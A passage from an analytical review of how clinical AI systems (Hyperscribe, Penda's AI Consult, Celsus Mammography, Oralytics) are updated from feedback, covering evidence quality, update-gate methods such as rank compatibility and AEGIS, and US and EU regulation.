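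Error reports fell from 78.6% of comments in September to 30.0% in December, while positive comments rose from 14.3% to 45.0%. The smallest counts that fit these percentages are 11 error reports in 14 comments and 6 in 20, and even with counts that small, chance alone would rarely produce such a large fall. But fewer complaints need not mean fewer errors, as the earlier discussion of scribe comments showed. Shah and colleagues argue that users had not lost interest, because they kept commenting and began to ask for new features. That argument is reasonable for users in general, but the most dissatisfied ones may still have stopped using the software or commenting on it.

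### Hyperscribe's seven versions

Canvas also tested seven versions of Hyperscribe on 823 cases, 736 of them from real visits by 168 patients. Two of 20 clinicians worked on each case independently. Each read the transcript and the patient's history, chose the best and worst of three to five Hyperscribe notes, and wrote a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good note. The team accepted a rubric only if a language model that applied it three times to each note always scored the best note above the worst. The benchmark's 1,646 rubrics took the clinicians 919 hours, or about 34 minutes each. Each version of Hyperscribe then wrote ten notes per case, which the language model scored.

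| Version | Main change | Median score | A quarter of notes scored below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (baseline) | 84.0% | 54.2% |
| 2 | Prompts and guardrails | 83.9% | 50.7% |
| 3 | Format of structured data | 83.6% | 50.0% |
| 4 | Instructions detected by note section | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| 5 | Newer foundation models | 94.7% | 81.0% |
| 6 | Smaller models for simpler tasks | 94.8% | 81.0% |
| 7 | Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 80.0% |

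The median stayed near 84% through the prompt and structural changes in versions 2 to 4. It rose to about 95% in version 5, when Hyperscribe switched to newer general-purpose language models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that better models seem to have contributed more than prompts or structure, so the rise is poor evidence that clinicians' comments improved the system, although they cite it in support of their whole process. If live users received the newer models that autumn, those models could also explain part of the fall in error reports.

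The comments may still have helped, even though the scores stayed flat. If Hyperscribe misattributed a statement in one note out of 20, correcting every such error would hardly change the median. Version 4 also did better than the baseline on the weakest notes, though not on the typical one. Counting misattributions in the notes each version has already written would test the effect of the comments more directly. Canvas could also run the original prompts with the newer models, since testing a version costs only about $3,600 in computing. If that combination also scored 95%, the prompt and structural changes would have added little to the score.

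The benchmark was more clearly useful for controlling costs. Version 6 cost an estimated 20% to 30% less to run than version 5, and its median score was no lower.

### How Penda Health changed AI Consult

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, an advice system used by Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship, provide most of the care. The system runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees are among the authors.

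In the first version, launched in February 2024, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. They used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda rebuilt the system to check the record automatically whenever a clinician finished an important field. A green tick now means the system found no problem, a yellow bell marks advice the clinician can open, and a red pop-up requires the clinician to acknowledge a serious concern.

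Tests before launch led to many small changes. Red alerts appeared too often when part of the patient's history was missing, so Penda made that threshold more lenient. It kept the alerts for missing vital signs. An early design showed nothing when there was no problem, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. Penda added the green tick to show them they could move on.

Penda gave the new version to half its clinicians on January 30, 2025, and kept adjusting it for a month. The team learned from surveys and online discussions that the system was asking for history that Penda doesn't routinely collect and for tests that its clinics don't offer, so they revised the prompts and thresholds. Staff also watched clinicians at work in every clinic and found that the advice arrived too late, because the system slowed down when many clinics called the model at once. Engineers rewrote the code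 and brought the average response time below three seconds.

Clinicians rated 12.5% of the 155,450 responses they received. About 13% of ratings were thumbs down in the first two weeks, compared with 4% to 7% in each later week. This suggests the changes helped, although clinicians may also have become used to the system.

Penda changed its rollout in response to usage data. The team tracked the share of visits "left in red", where the last check of some part of the record still found a serious problem. For comparison, it ran the system in shadow mode for the other clinicians, recording alerts without showing them. After a month, clinicians who could see the alerts left only slightly fewer visits in red than those who couldn't.

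Penda's team reviewed a number of red alerts and found them generally good, so it tried to change how clinicians responded rather than make the alerts more lenient. Colleagues at each clinic coached the clinicians, and Penda told each clinician their own left-in-red rate and how it compared with others'. The rate fell from 35–40% to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed near 40% among the rest. A more lenient threshold would have lowered the rate in both groups, so the gap must come from what clinicians did. But the clinicians knew that Penda was ranking them on this rate, and they could sometimes clear an alert by writing more in the record.

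The first month also showed the danger of adjusting a system while clinicians are using it to treat patients. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult generated several red alerts. At that time the alerts did not always appear, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

### What the Penda results show

Penda randomly chose half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to receive AI Consult, and the study compared nearly 40,000 visits. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the system rated the records of 5,666 visits. The table shows how much lower the error rate was in the group with AI Consult relative to the other group.

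| Type of error | First month | Main period (March 1 to April 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

In the main period, about 57% of visits without the system had treatment errors, compared with about 49% of visits with it. This comparison measures the combined effect of the system and the coaching. It doesn't isolate the effect of the changes Penda made in response to feedback, because no group kept using the January version.

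The difference between the two periods comes closest to testing those changes, but clinicians in the main period also had coaching and more practice with the system. Korom and colleagues cite the difference as evidence for the coaching, though it could also have arisen by chance. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the change in the treatment result, and the result for choosing tests moved in the opposite direction.

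The physicians judged care only from the records, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, which can make the same care look better. The physicians often disagreed about whether a record contained an error, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

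*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial at Penda with 103 clinical officers and 9,347 patients. This time the prompt was fixed, and nobody offered incentives to use the system. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits with unresolved symptoms, unplanned higher-level care, and safety events such as missed diagnoses. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

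The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The trial began in the same network four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the control group may have already learned from AI Consult, which would make the two groups more alike. An expert panel again found better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI Consult group. The two studies provide good evidence that AI Consult improves what clinicians record and plan, but no clear evidence that patients recover better.

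The trial tested the finished system, not the process used to develop it, but its results support Penda's decision to check the alerts before changing them. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians disregarded 23% of the alerts and only partly followed another 57%. Overall, the panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 72% of cases. A developer who treated every ignored alert as a false alarm would have removed many useful ones.

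The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice, and two of the authors hold stock options in Penda.

### Mammography in Moscow

The Moscow health department runs a programme that tests commercial AI products on the city's medical images. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, 2025) follows one of these products, Celsus Mammography, which marks possible signs of breast cancer. Two of the authors work for the software's developer, and most of the others work for the centre that tested it. Between March 2021 and December 2022, the software processed about 593,000 examinations from 112 medical facilities.

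Radiologists read each examination after the software and could click to agree or disagree with its output. Thirty-three volunteers clicked 8,406 times, equivalent to about 1.4% of examinations, and agreed 79.2% of the time. Vasilev and colleagues set no pass mark for agreement because they considered these opinions subjective. This was sensible because the radiologists had already seen the output. The paper gives one agreement figure for the whole period, so readers can't tell whether agreement rose as the software changed.

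The main accuracy test used 100 examinations, half of which had suspicious findings. Biopsies had confirmed the cancers. To pass, a version needed an AUC of at least 0.81, and none of its accuracy measures could be more than 10% below the developer's claims.

| Version | Time of test | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14.0 | Before clinical use | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 0.15.0 | Before clinical use | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
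| 0.16.0 | After the update in month 9 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 0.17.0 | After the update in month 15 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| 0.18.0 | Before the city's health insurance adopted it in January 2023 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

The improvement from 0.73 to 0.81 came before radiologists used the software in routine work. The first version failed the test, so the developer added training data, improved the image processing and changed the neural network.

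Clinicians' feedback influenced the next update. Radiologists wanted functions relevant to their work, and the developer added a category for fibrocystic changes and a version of the standard BI-RADS scale, which grades how suspicious a mammogram is. But the same update also included more training data and a new way of estimating probabilities, which more likely explain the higher AUC. Version 0.17.0 also combined new categories with more data and a different network. The software improved in the tests, but they didn't measure how much of the improvement came from radiologists' comments.

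With only 100 examinations, the margin of error for an AUC of 0.81 is about 0.09 either way, so the version that narrowly passed could have been well below the required standard. The fall from 0.94 to 0.91 is also too small to interpret. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole rise from 0.73 to 0.91. However, the programme used the same 100 examinations each time and sent reports on the results to the developer, so later versions may have become better suited to this test than to mammograms in general.

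An expert radiologist also graded a random sample of outputs each month. The scores generally rose but dipped in months 15 and 16. Vasilev and colleagues attribute the dip to a new expert taking over in month 15, but version 0.17.0 arrived in the same month, so the software could also have caused it. If both experts had graded the same sample of old and new outputs, the centre could have told these explanations apart.

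The average share of examinations with technical defects, such as a missing output or an incomplete analysis, fell from 9% to 1%. Better software may not account for the whole drop, since some of the defects came from mammography machine settings and technicians' mistakes.

### Automatic updates in Oralytics

In all three clinical cases, people read the feedback and decided what to change. Oralytics, which Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, instead updated its own policy every week. The system encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush well. The trial enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles and gave each of them a phone app and an electric toothbrush with sensors. Twice a day for 70 days, the system decided whether to send a message. According to *Designing Reinforcement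 Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022), the messages were about prizes for the user or a favourite charity, feedback on earlier brushing, or general information.

The feedback consisted of patients' behaviour, mainly how well they brushed, and included no judgements from clinicians. From this behaviour, the system estimated the advantage of sending a message over not sending one:

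A(s) = f(s) · β

Here s is the participant's current situation, f(s) is a list of numbers describing it, such as recent brushing and app use, and β is a list of weights that the system learns. The system keeps a probability distribution over the weights rather than a single value for each, and this distribution narrows as data accumulate.

Oralytics uses a variant of Thompson sampling, a method that sends the message with a probability equal to the chance that A(s) is positive. If the estimated advantage is half a standard error above zero, that chance is 69%. If four times as much data halves the standard error and leaves the estimate unchanged, the chance rises to 84%. The system therefore experiments more at first and less as its estimates become more precise. Oralytics replaces the cut-off at zero with a smooth curve, so its probabilities differ from these.

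Every Sunday, the system recalculated the weights from all participants' data. Trella and colleagues chose one shared model over a separate model for each person because each person contributed only 140 decisions to learn from. The disadvantage is that a person who responds unusually to messages gets a policy based mostly on other people's behaviour.

The system sends messages at random with known probabilities, so its records avoid much of the difficulty with logged decisions described earlier. Random decisions are easy to justify here because a wrong one leads only to an unwanted or missing reminder about brushing.

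The researchers had to register the algorithm before the trial, and they designed it to run without improvised changes. Its safeguards were therefore also fixed in advance:

- If a phone failed to receive a new schedule, it used the previous one.
- If the system couldn't calculate a schedule, it sent each message with a probability of 50%.
- If data were missing or malformed, the system left them out of the weekly update.

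*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes a pilot version that researchers first tried on ten people. An engineering fault in the main trial still made the data from seven of the 79 participants unusable.

The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and showed that weekly automatic updates were feasible. All participants received the adaptive policy, so there was no fixed-policy group for testing whether the updates improved brushing. Trella and colleagues planned a randomised controlled trial as the next phase.

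### Comparing the four systems

| | Hyperscribe | AI Consult | Celsus Mammography | Oralytics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Clinicians' comments | Surveys, observation and responses to alerts | Test results, expert review and radiologists' feedback | Brushing and app use |
| Who decides on a change | Canvas Medical's team | Penda's clinical and technical teams | The developer | The algorithm, every week |
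| Test before release | Scores on 823 cases | Trials by staff and clinicians before launch | 100 examinations, for changes to the model's architecture | Ten-person pilot, but no separate test of each weekly update |
| Outcome measured | Rubric scores and the mix of comments | Errors in records and patients' recovery | Accuracy, expert scores and technical defects | Brushing quality |
| Main confounder | Newer foundation models | Coaching and practice | More training data and new architectures | No group with a fixed policy |

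Penda could have used its shadow mode to isolate the effect of feedback on its advice system. It could have kept the January prompts running unseen alongside the revised ones, so that both produced alerts for the same visits. Physicians could have judged the alerts without knowing which version produced them. The patients, clinicians and underlying model would have been the same for both versions, so a consistent difference in quality would have come from the revisions. To find out whether the revised alerts also led to better care, Penda would have had to randomly assign clinicians to the old or new version.

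## Tests and rules for releasing an update

An update gate is a test that a retrained model or rewritten prompt must pass before it replaces the one in use. The most obvious test is whether the new version has a better average score than the old one, but a version that passes can still do worse for some patients or make mistakes where clinicians had learned to trust the old version.

### Who loses when a model improves

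Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, simulated a common kind of update, adding laboratory results to a hospital's risk model. They used 78,475 emergency department visits and predicted, three hours after arrival, which patients the hospital would admit. About one patient in six had no laboratory results by then. The table compares the updated model with one retrained on the same visits without laboratory results. Each model flagged the 20% of visits with the highest predicted risk.

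| Version | AUC | Admitted patients flagged | Admitted patients without results flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained on the old inputs | 0.767 | 35.9% | 18.8% |
| Updated with laboratory results | 0.802 | 38.4% | 4.2% |
| Same update, separate thresholds | 0.802 | 38.1% | 18.7% |

The update found more of the admitted patients overall, but very few of those who had not yet had a test. In a typical test set, it flagged 38 of about 889 such patients, compared with 167 after ordinary retraining. At a second hospital, the share flagged similarly fell from 22.6% to 4.9%.

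Most of the loss occurred because the model learned that untested patients are probably less ill. That is true on average, and the update's risk estimates for untested patients were closer to their real admission rate than the retrained model's. A calibration check would therefore have favoured the update. But staff working down the list would have left the patients the hospital knew least about until last.

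Separate alert thresholds for tested and untested patients solved most of the problem with almost no downside, but did not fully solve it for untested Black patients at the first hospital. The list flagged 11.7% of the patients in this group whom the hospital later admitted, compared with 14.2% after ordinary retraining. The study is a simulation with one prediction per visit. In a live system, a patient's score might rise once test results arrived, so the harm could be a delayed alert rather than a missed patient.

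### Compatibility with the old version

Clinicians learn from experience where a system tends to fail. A doctor who knows that a risk score is unreliable for dialysis patients will check those patients herself. If an update improves the score for dialysis patients but makes it worse for patients with heart failure, she may keep checking the dialysis patients instead of those with heart failure.

Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, proposed a way to measure how much of the old version's correct behaviour an update keeps. Like AUC, it uses pairs of patients, one who had the event and one who didn't, and a model ranks a pair correctly if it gives the first patient the higher risk. Rank-based compatibility is then:

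C = (pairs both versions rank correctly) / (pairs the old version ranks correctly)

Suppose patients A and B deteriorated and patients C, D and E did not, which makes six pairs.

| Version | Order, highest risk first | Pairs ranked correctly | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | A, C, B, D, E | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
| New | B, D, A, C, E | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |

The old version wrongly put C above B. The new one corrects that mistake but wrongly puts D above A. Of the five pairs the old version ranked correctly, the new one also ranks four correctly, so the compatibility is 4/5, or 80%, although the AUC has not changed.

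If the old version's AUC is above 0.5 and the new version's is at least as high, compatibility can't be lower than (AUC of old + AUC of new − 1) / AUC of old. In the example, this minimum is also 80%, so the update is as disruptive as it could be with those AUCs. For two versions that both have an AUC of 0.80, the minimum is 75%, so a team that looked only at AUC could miss the loss of up to a quarter of the old version's correct rankings.

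Ötles and colleagues also added a penalty for incompatibility to the training objective. When they used this penalty to update a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, compatibility rose by 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.035) without a significant loss of AUC. The gain is small, and the compatibility measure only estimates the effect on clinicians' expectations, because it is calculated without asking clinicians.

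High compatibility can also be misleading. Siddappa and colleagues point out that an update copying the old model has 100% compatibility but corrects nothing, so they also report the share of old errors that an update fixes. In another experiment, they froze the original model and added only a term for laboratory results. The order of untested patients relative to one another did not change, but tested patients moved ahead of them, so the list flagged only 7.3% of the untested patients whom the hospital later admitted.

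Some reordering of patients is unavoidable when a model is retrained. Siddappa and colleagues cite work by Lopez-Martinez and colleagues in which retraining a model on the same data changed individual patients' predictions but not the AUC. In Siddappa and colleagues' own admission experiment, ordinary retraining reversed 4.0% of the correctly ranked pairs of untested patients, and the laboratory update reversed 5.7%. A hospital should therefore judge an update by how much more it reorders patients than ordinary retraining does.

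### How small losses add up

Test results are uncertain, so a team can rarely prove that a new version is at least as good as the old one on every measure. Release rules therefore often allow a small loss in performance, up to a limit called the non-inferiority margin. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies what happens when a company uses such a margin repeatedly. Under the paper's rule, an update is acceptable if no measure falls by more than the margin and at least one improves.

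In one simulation, the margin was five percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity. Each update lowered one by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25 points, alternating which one fell. The table shows this pattern starting from 90% for each, ignoring chance variation in the tests.

| Update | Sensitivity | Specificity | Acceptable compared with the previous version? |
|---|---|---|---|
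| Original | 90.0% | 90.0% | – |
| 1 | 87.5% | 91.25% | Yes |
| 2 | 88.75% | 88.75% | Yes |
| 3 | 86.25% | 90.0% | Yes |
| 4 | 87.5% | 87.5% | Yes |
| 8 | 85.0% | 85.0% | Yes |

After eight acceptable updates, both measures are five points lower. Drug researchers call this "bio-creep" when a series of new drugs, each slightly worse than the last, passes the same kind of test. It can happen even if the company is careful. For example, the company might replace an expensive input with a cheaper one, or simplify the model to make it easier to explain.

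A gate that also compared each candidate with the original would have stopped this decline at the second update, where neither measure is better than at the start. But if a gate compares candidates only with the original, then after years of improvement it can approve a version much worse than the current one. In a second simulation, where proposed models first improved and then alternately declined and improved, comparing only with the original performed about as badly as approving every candidate.

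A bad update can also pass a test by chance. If a company tests 20 unacceptable updates and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Feng and colleagues therefore propose comparing each candidate with every version approved before it, and dividing a fixed allowance for error among all the tests in a given period. A second policy restores some of the allowance whenever a new version proves better than the previous benchmark.

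These policies controlled the decline in the simulations, but they approved updates more slowly. When the proposed models improved for a time and then fluctuated, the policy that compared each candidate only with its predecessor had the best average performance, because its tests were easier to pass. The results also depend on the patient population staying the same. If it changes, a version that looks worse today may be the better one next year.

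### An update gate in order

Before releasing an update, developers can test each version on the same fixed set of cases, which they never use for training. Hyperscribe's 823 cases served this purpose. Repeated use makes such a test less reliable, as may have happened with the 100 mammography examinations in Moscow. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), several of whom work for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describe an existing remedy, which is to report results only in coarse steps and divide the permitted error rate among all the planned updates. With ten updates and a total of 5%, each is tested at 0.5%. This division is stricter than necessary because successive versions resemble one another, and the researchers' own method takes that into account. In their analyses, it still controlled bad approvals and let through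 substantially more good updates.

The team should also set a performance floor for each subgroup, so that a gain for most patients can't hide a loss for a few. The subgroups should include patients who lack any newly added data, along with the usual groups defined by age, sex and race. Floors are hard to test in small groups. If 100 patients in a group had the event and the model found 80 of them, the margin of error is about eight points either way, so the test can't reliably detect a fall from 80% to 75%. The team may have to collect more cases from that group before it can apply a meaningful floor.

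If the candidate passes, the hospital can run it silently beside the old version, as Penda did in shadow mode. Reviewers then need to check only the cases where the versions disagree. Suppose the two versions give different yes-or-no answers for 100 of 2,000 patients, and reviewers find the new version right in 60 cases and the old one right in 40. The new version made 20 fewer errors, even though nobody knows how often both versions were wrong. The comparison is less reliable for a risk predictor, because the old version's alerts may already have changed what happened to the patients. Silent running also can't show how clinicians will respond to the new version.

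The hospital can test an update through a staged release, starting with a few clinicians or one ward. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, suggests a more formal approach called an adaptive platform trial. Researchers would randomly assign patients or clinicians to different versions under one protocol, adding new versions and retiring old ones during the trial. Each stage needs enough time and enough cases. If a scribe's new version produces no serious errors in its first 300 notes, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. The hospital would need about 3,000 notes without a serious error to be reasonably sure that the rate was below 0.1%.

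Duke's health system releases reusable tasks in stages in Scout, a system that searches and summarises patient records. According to *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026), a task moves from one person to a small group and then to all eligible users, with stricter evaluation each time. Users had run 752 different tasks by the end of the study, but only two had been approved for the whole health system. The approval process may be strict or slow, or most tasks may have been useful only to the people who ran them. The developers had not independently validated the evaluation thresholds.

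Finally, the hospital should decide in advance what would trigger a rollback, and keep the old model together with its prompts, thresholds and input formats. Restoring the old model doesn't undo the effects of a faulty update, since a wrong dose may already be in a signed note. Duke logs every use of a task with its response and citations, so when staff discover a defect, they can identify who may have been affected. If the system is built on another company's language model, the hospital should also check that the supplier will keep the old model available.

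### AEGIS, a gate in software

Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe an automated gate that a team led from Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm built and tested. After each round of retraining, AEGIS checks the new version on a fixed test set and compares the latest patients' data with earlier data. It then makes the first of these decisions that applies:

- Reject: the new version falls below a safety floor.
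- Clinical review: it is only just above the floor, or has lost too much accuracy compared with a fixed reference.
- Conditional approval: it performs well enough, but the data have shifted moderately or another check, such as fairness, raises a concern. The team can release it with extra monitoring.
- Approve: it passes every check.

AEGIS has a separate alarm for the version already in use. Rejecting a bad update does not help patients if that version is also failing. When AEGIS rejects an update and raises this alarm, the hospital has no safe version to run.

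The researchers tested AEGIS on a sepsis model, with public intensive-care data. The first rounds used ordinary data from one hospital, and the researchers designed the later rounds to produce particular decisions.

| Round | New data | Sensitivity | AUC | New version | Alarm about old version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Same hospital | 0.72–0.75 | 0.92 | Approve | No |
| 6 | Second hospital | 0.81 | 0.92 | Conditional approval | No |
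| 7 | Training data contaminated with another site's | 0.702 | 0.92 | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 patients with extreme values | 0.697 | 0.92 | Approve | Yes |
| 9 | Clean data | 0.82 | 0.92 | Approve | No |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 0.43 | 0.91 | Reject | Yes |

In round 10, the model missed more than half of the sepsis cases, but its AUC hardly changed, so it would have passed a release test based on AUC alone.

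The decision in round 8 is harder to defend. AEGIS approved the new version even though it was slightly less sensitive than the one AEGIS had sent for clinical review a round earlier. The researchers' comparison shows that a simpler configuration, without the alarm, would have sent the new version for review. They argue that a risk to the version in use strengthens the case for replacing it. That is true only if the replacement performs better on the unusual patients, but the sensitivity they cite for approval was measured on the fixed test set.

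They also tested whether AEGIS could detect real differences between two hospitals' patients. Its drift score separated the two hospitals' batches perfectly once each batch had at least 100 patients. But at the preset threshold, it flagged none of the second hospital's 100-patient batches, 11% of its 200-patient batches and all of its 500-patient batches, so a small hospital might wait months to see enough patients for a warning. It raised no false alarms in 100 batches from the original hospital, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

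A second test used software that outlines brain tumours, with real changes in the mix of patients. It measured accuracy with the Dice score, which rates the overlap with an expert's outline from 0 to 1. AEGIS rejected the first two updates and approved the next five, two of them with alarms. The last approved update scored 0.742 on the fixed test set. The next five scored 0.723, 0.714, 0.706, 0.707 and 0.698, and AEGIS rejected them all for doing worse than the last released version.

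Afdideh and colleagues found that a tolerance slightly above 0.019 would have approved all five versions. Each approval would have lowered the standard for the next version, so the score would have fallen by 0.044 in total. Feng and colleagues had simulated this gradual decline, and here it appears with models trained on real scans. However, the rejected versions generally scored higher on the incoming patients than earlier versions had. The new scans may have been easier, or the fixed test set may no longer have resembled the patients the software would see. A team should review its test set from time to time but keep the old cases so it can still compare versions.

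AEGIS has not yet governed a system in patient care. Its thresholds are illustrative, and the sepsis model used data from each patient's whole stay, which a real early-warning system would not have. The drift score measures each input separately, so it can't detect a change in how the inputs relate to one another or to the outcome.

### How often to update

The argument for frequent updates is that, without them, a model becomes less accurate as patients and clinical practice change. *Guiding principles for the responsible development of artificial intelligence tools for healthcare* describes it as necessary to have a way to change approved software while it is in use.

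*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested such updating on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The model predicted death in hospital within two weeks. To avoid waiting for outcomes, the researchers checked for a statistically significant difference between the model's outputs for recent patients and its outputs for earlier ones.

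The method detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, D-dimer and BNP. With these changes, the AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. The method also detected a shift in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19. But it detected no shift when two hospitals changed to a more sensitive troponin test, so a new laboratory test isn't always a reason to update.

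In simulated use from March 2019 to August 2020, updates triggered by a detected shift worked better than updates at fixed intervals. Updating every 120 days on the previous 60 days of data worked best, and longer training made the model forget earlier patterns. Subasri and colleagues warn that other hospitals would need different settings. Recent data are also the most likely to reflect the model's own influence, the problem Adam and colleagues simulated.

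The study reports that triggered updating raised the AUC by 0.44 compared with a locked model during the pandemic. This figure is hard to believe. An AUC can't exceed 1, so the locked model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than chance, yet the model had scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the disease groups the paper describes. The gains from the study's other training methods were about 0.04 or 0.05. It is plausible that updating helped, but the size of the gain needs confirmation.

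The case against frequent updates is that they outpace validation. *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* points out that definitive outcomes often arrive late, so it recommends reassessment in stages rather than continuous learning from outcomes. If a hospital updates a six-month mortality predictor monthly, it will have replaced the model six times by the time it learns whether a version's first patients survived, so it will always be using a version that nobody has fully checked in practice.

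*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes a method that approves updates readily while past performance predicts future performance, and more cautiously when it doesn't. The method can also abstain, leaving the clinician without a prediction. Suppose the worst possible error carries a penalty of 1, an abstention 0.2, and the hospital allows a margin of 0.05. The method then keeps the average penalty at or below 0.25, provided that the patient population changes gradually. A system could meet that limit by abstaining every time, so the hospital also has to track how often the system gives a prediction.

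Feng's method requires correct outcomes for a representative sample of patients in every period, so it suits some systems better than others. Reviewers can check a sample of an AI scribe's notes against recordings within days, so monthly updates are reasonable. A mortality predictor should be updated less often, unless monitoring reveals a serious fault. Even then, returning to an earlier version or adjusting a threshold may be safer than releasing a newly trained model.

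### US and EU rules

By June 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices that use AI, according to Afdideh and colleagues. Companies generally lock these products after authorisation. A company needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use.

A predetermined change control plan lets a company get approval for some changes in advance. Under guidance the FDA issued in August 2025, the plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without another submission. The guidance is not legally binding.

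For example, a company that retrains image-reading software on radiologists' corrections would need no new submission if its plan covers the retraining and the new version passes the planned tests. Without a plan, the company would have to assess whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Adding a new type of finding at radiologists' request, as the developer of Celsus Mammography did in Moscow, would be more likely to need a new review in the United States. Moving a button usually would not need one, but the company should still document the change.

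The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions, which the FDA interprets in separate guidance. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information about a patient or from sources such as guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decisions. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software. Software that reads medical images fails the first condition, and a risk score fails the last if the doctor can't see how it was reached.

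In the European Union, the Medical Devices Regulation remains the main law for these products and requires companies to monitor them after sale. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which generally include AI medical devices that need outside assessment. Its Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, and to mitigate any such feedback loops. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life.

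Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a "substantial modification" to a system requires a new assessment. Changes to a learning system do not count as substantial if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. This resembles the American plan, but Afdideh and colleagues stress that no EU instrument is yet a full equivalent, and that it is still unclear which unplanned changes are substantial. Even if the AI Act allows a change, the company must also satisfy the Medical Devices Regulation.

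The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a National Law Review article from July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Monitoring requirements are poor at catching a slow decline in performance if regulators rely on reports of individual incidents. Afdideh and colleagues cite Babic and colleagues' study of 943 reports in the FDA's adverse event database. A gradual loss of accuracy doesn't count as an adverse event, so the database can't be used to detect it. A company or hospital has to find it by measuring performance across many patients.

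Scribes that only document a visit are usually outside device law in both places, because they don't diagnose or recommend treatment. A vendor can therefore retrain such a scribe on clinicians' edits and release it without any regulator checking the new version. A hospital that wants some control over updates has to get it through the contract, for instance by requiring notice of every new version, time to test it on the hospital's own recordings, and the right to return to the previous version.
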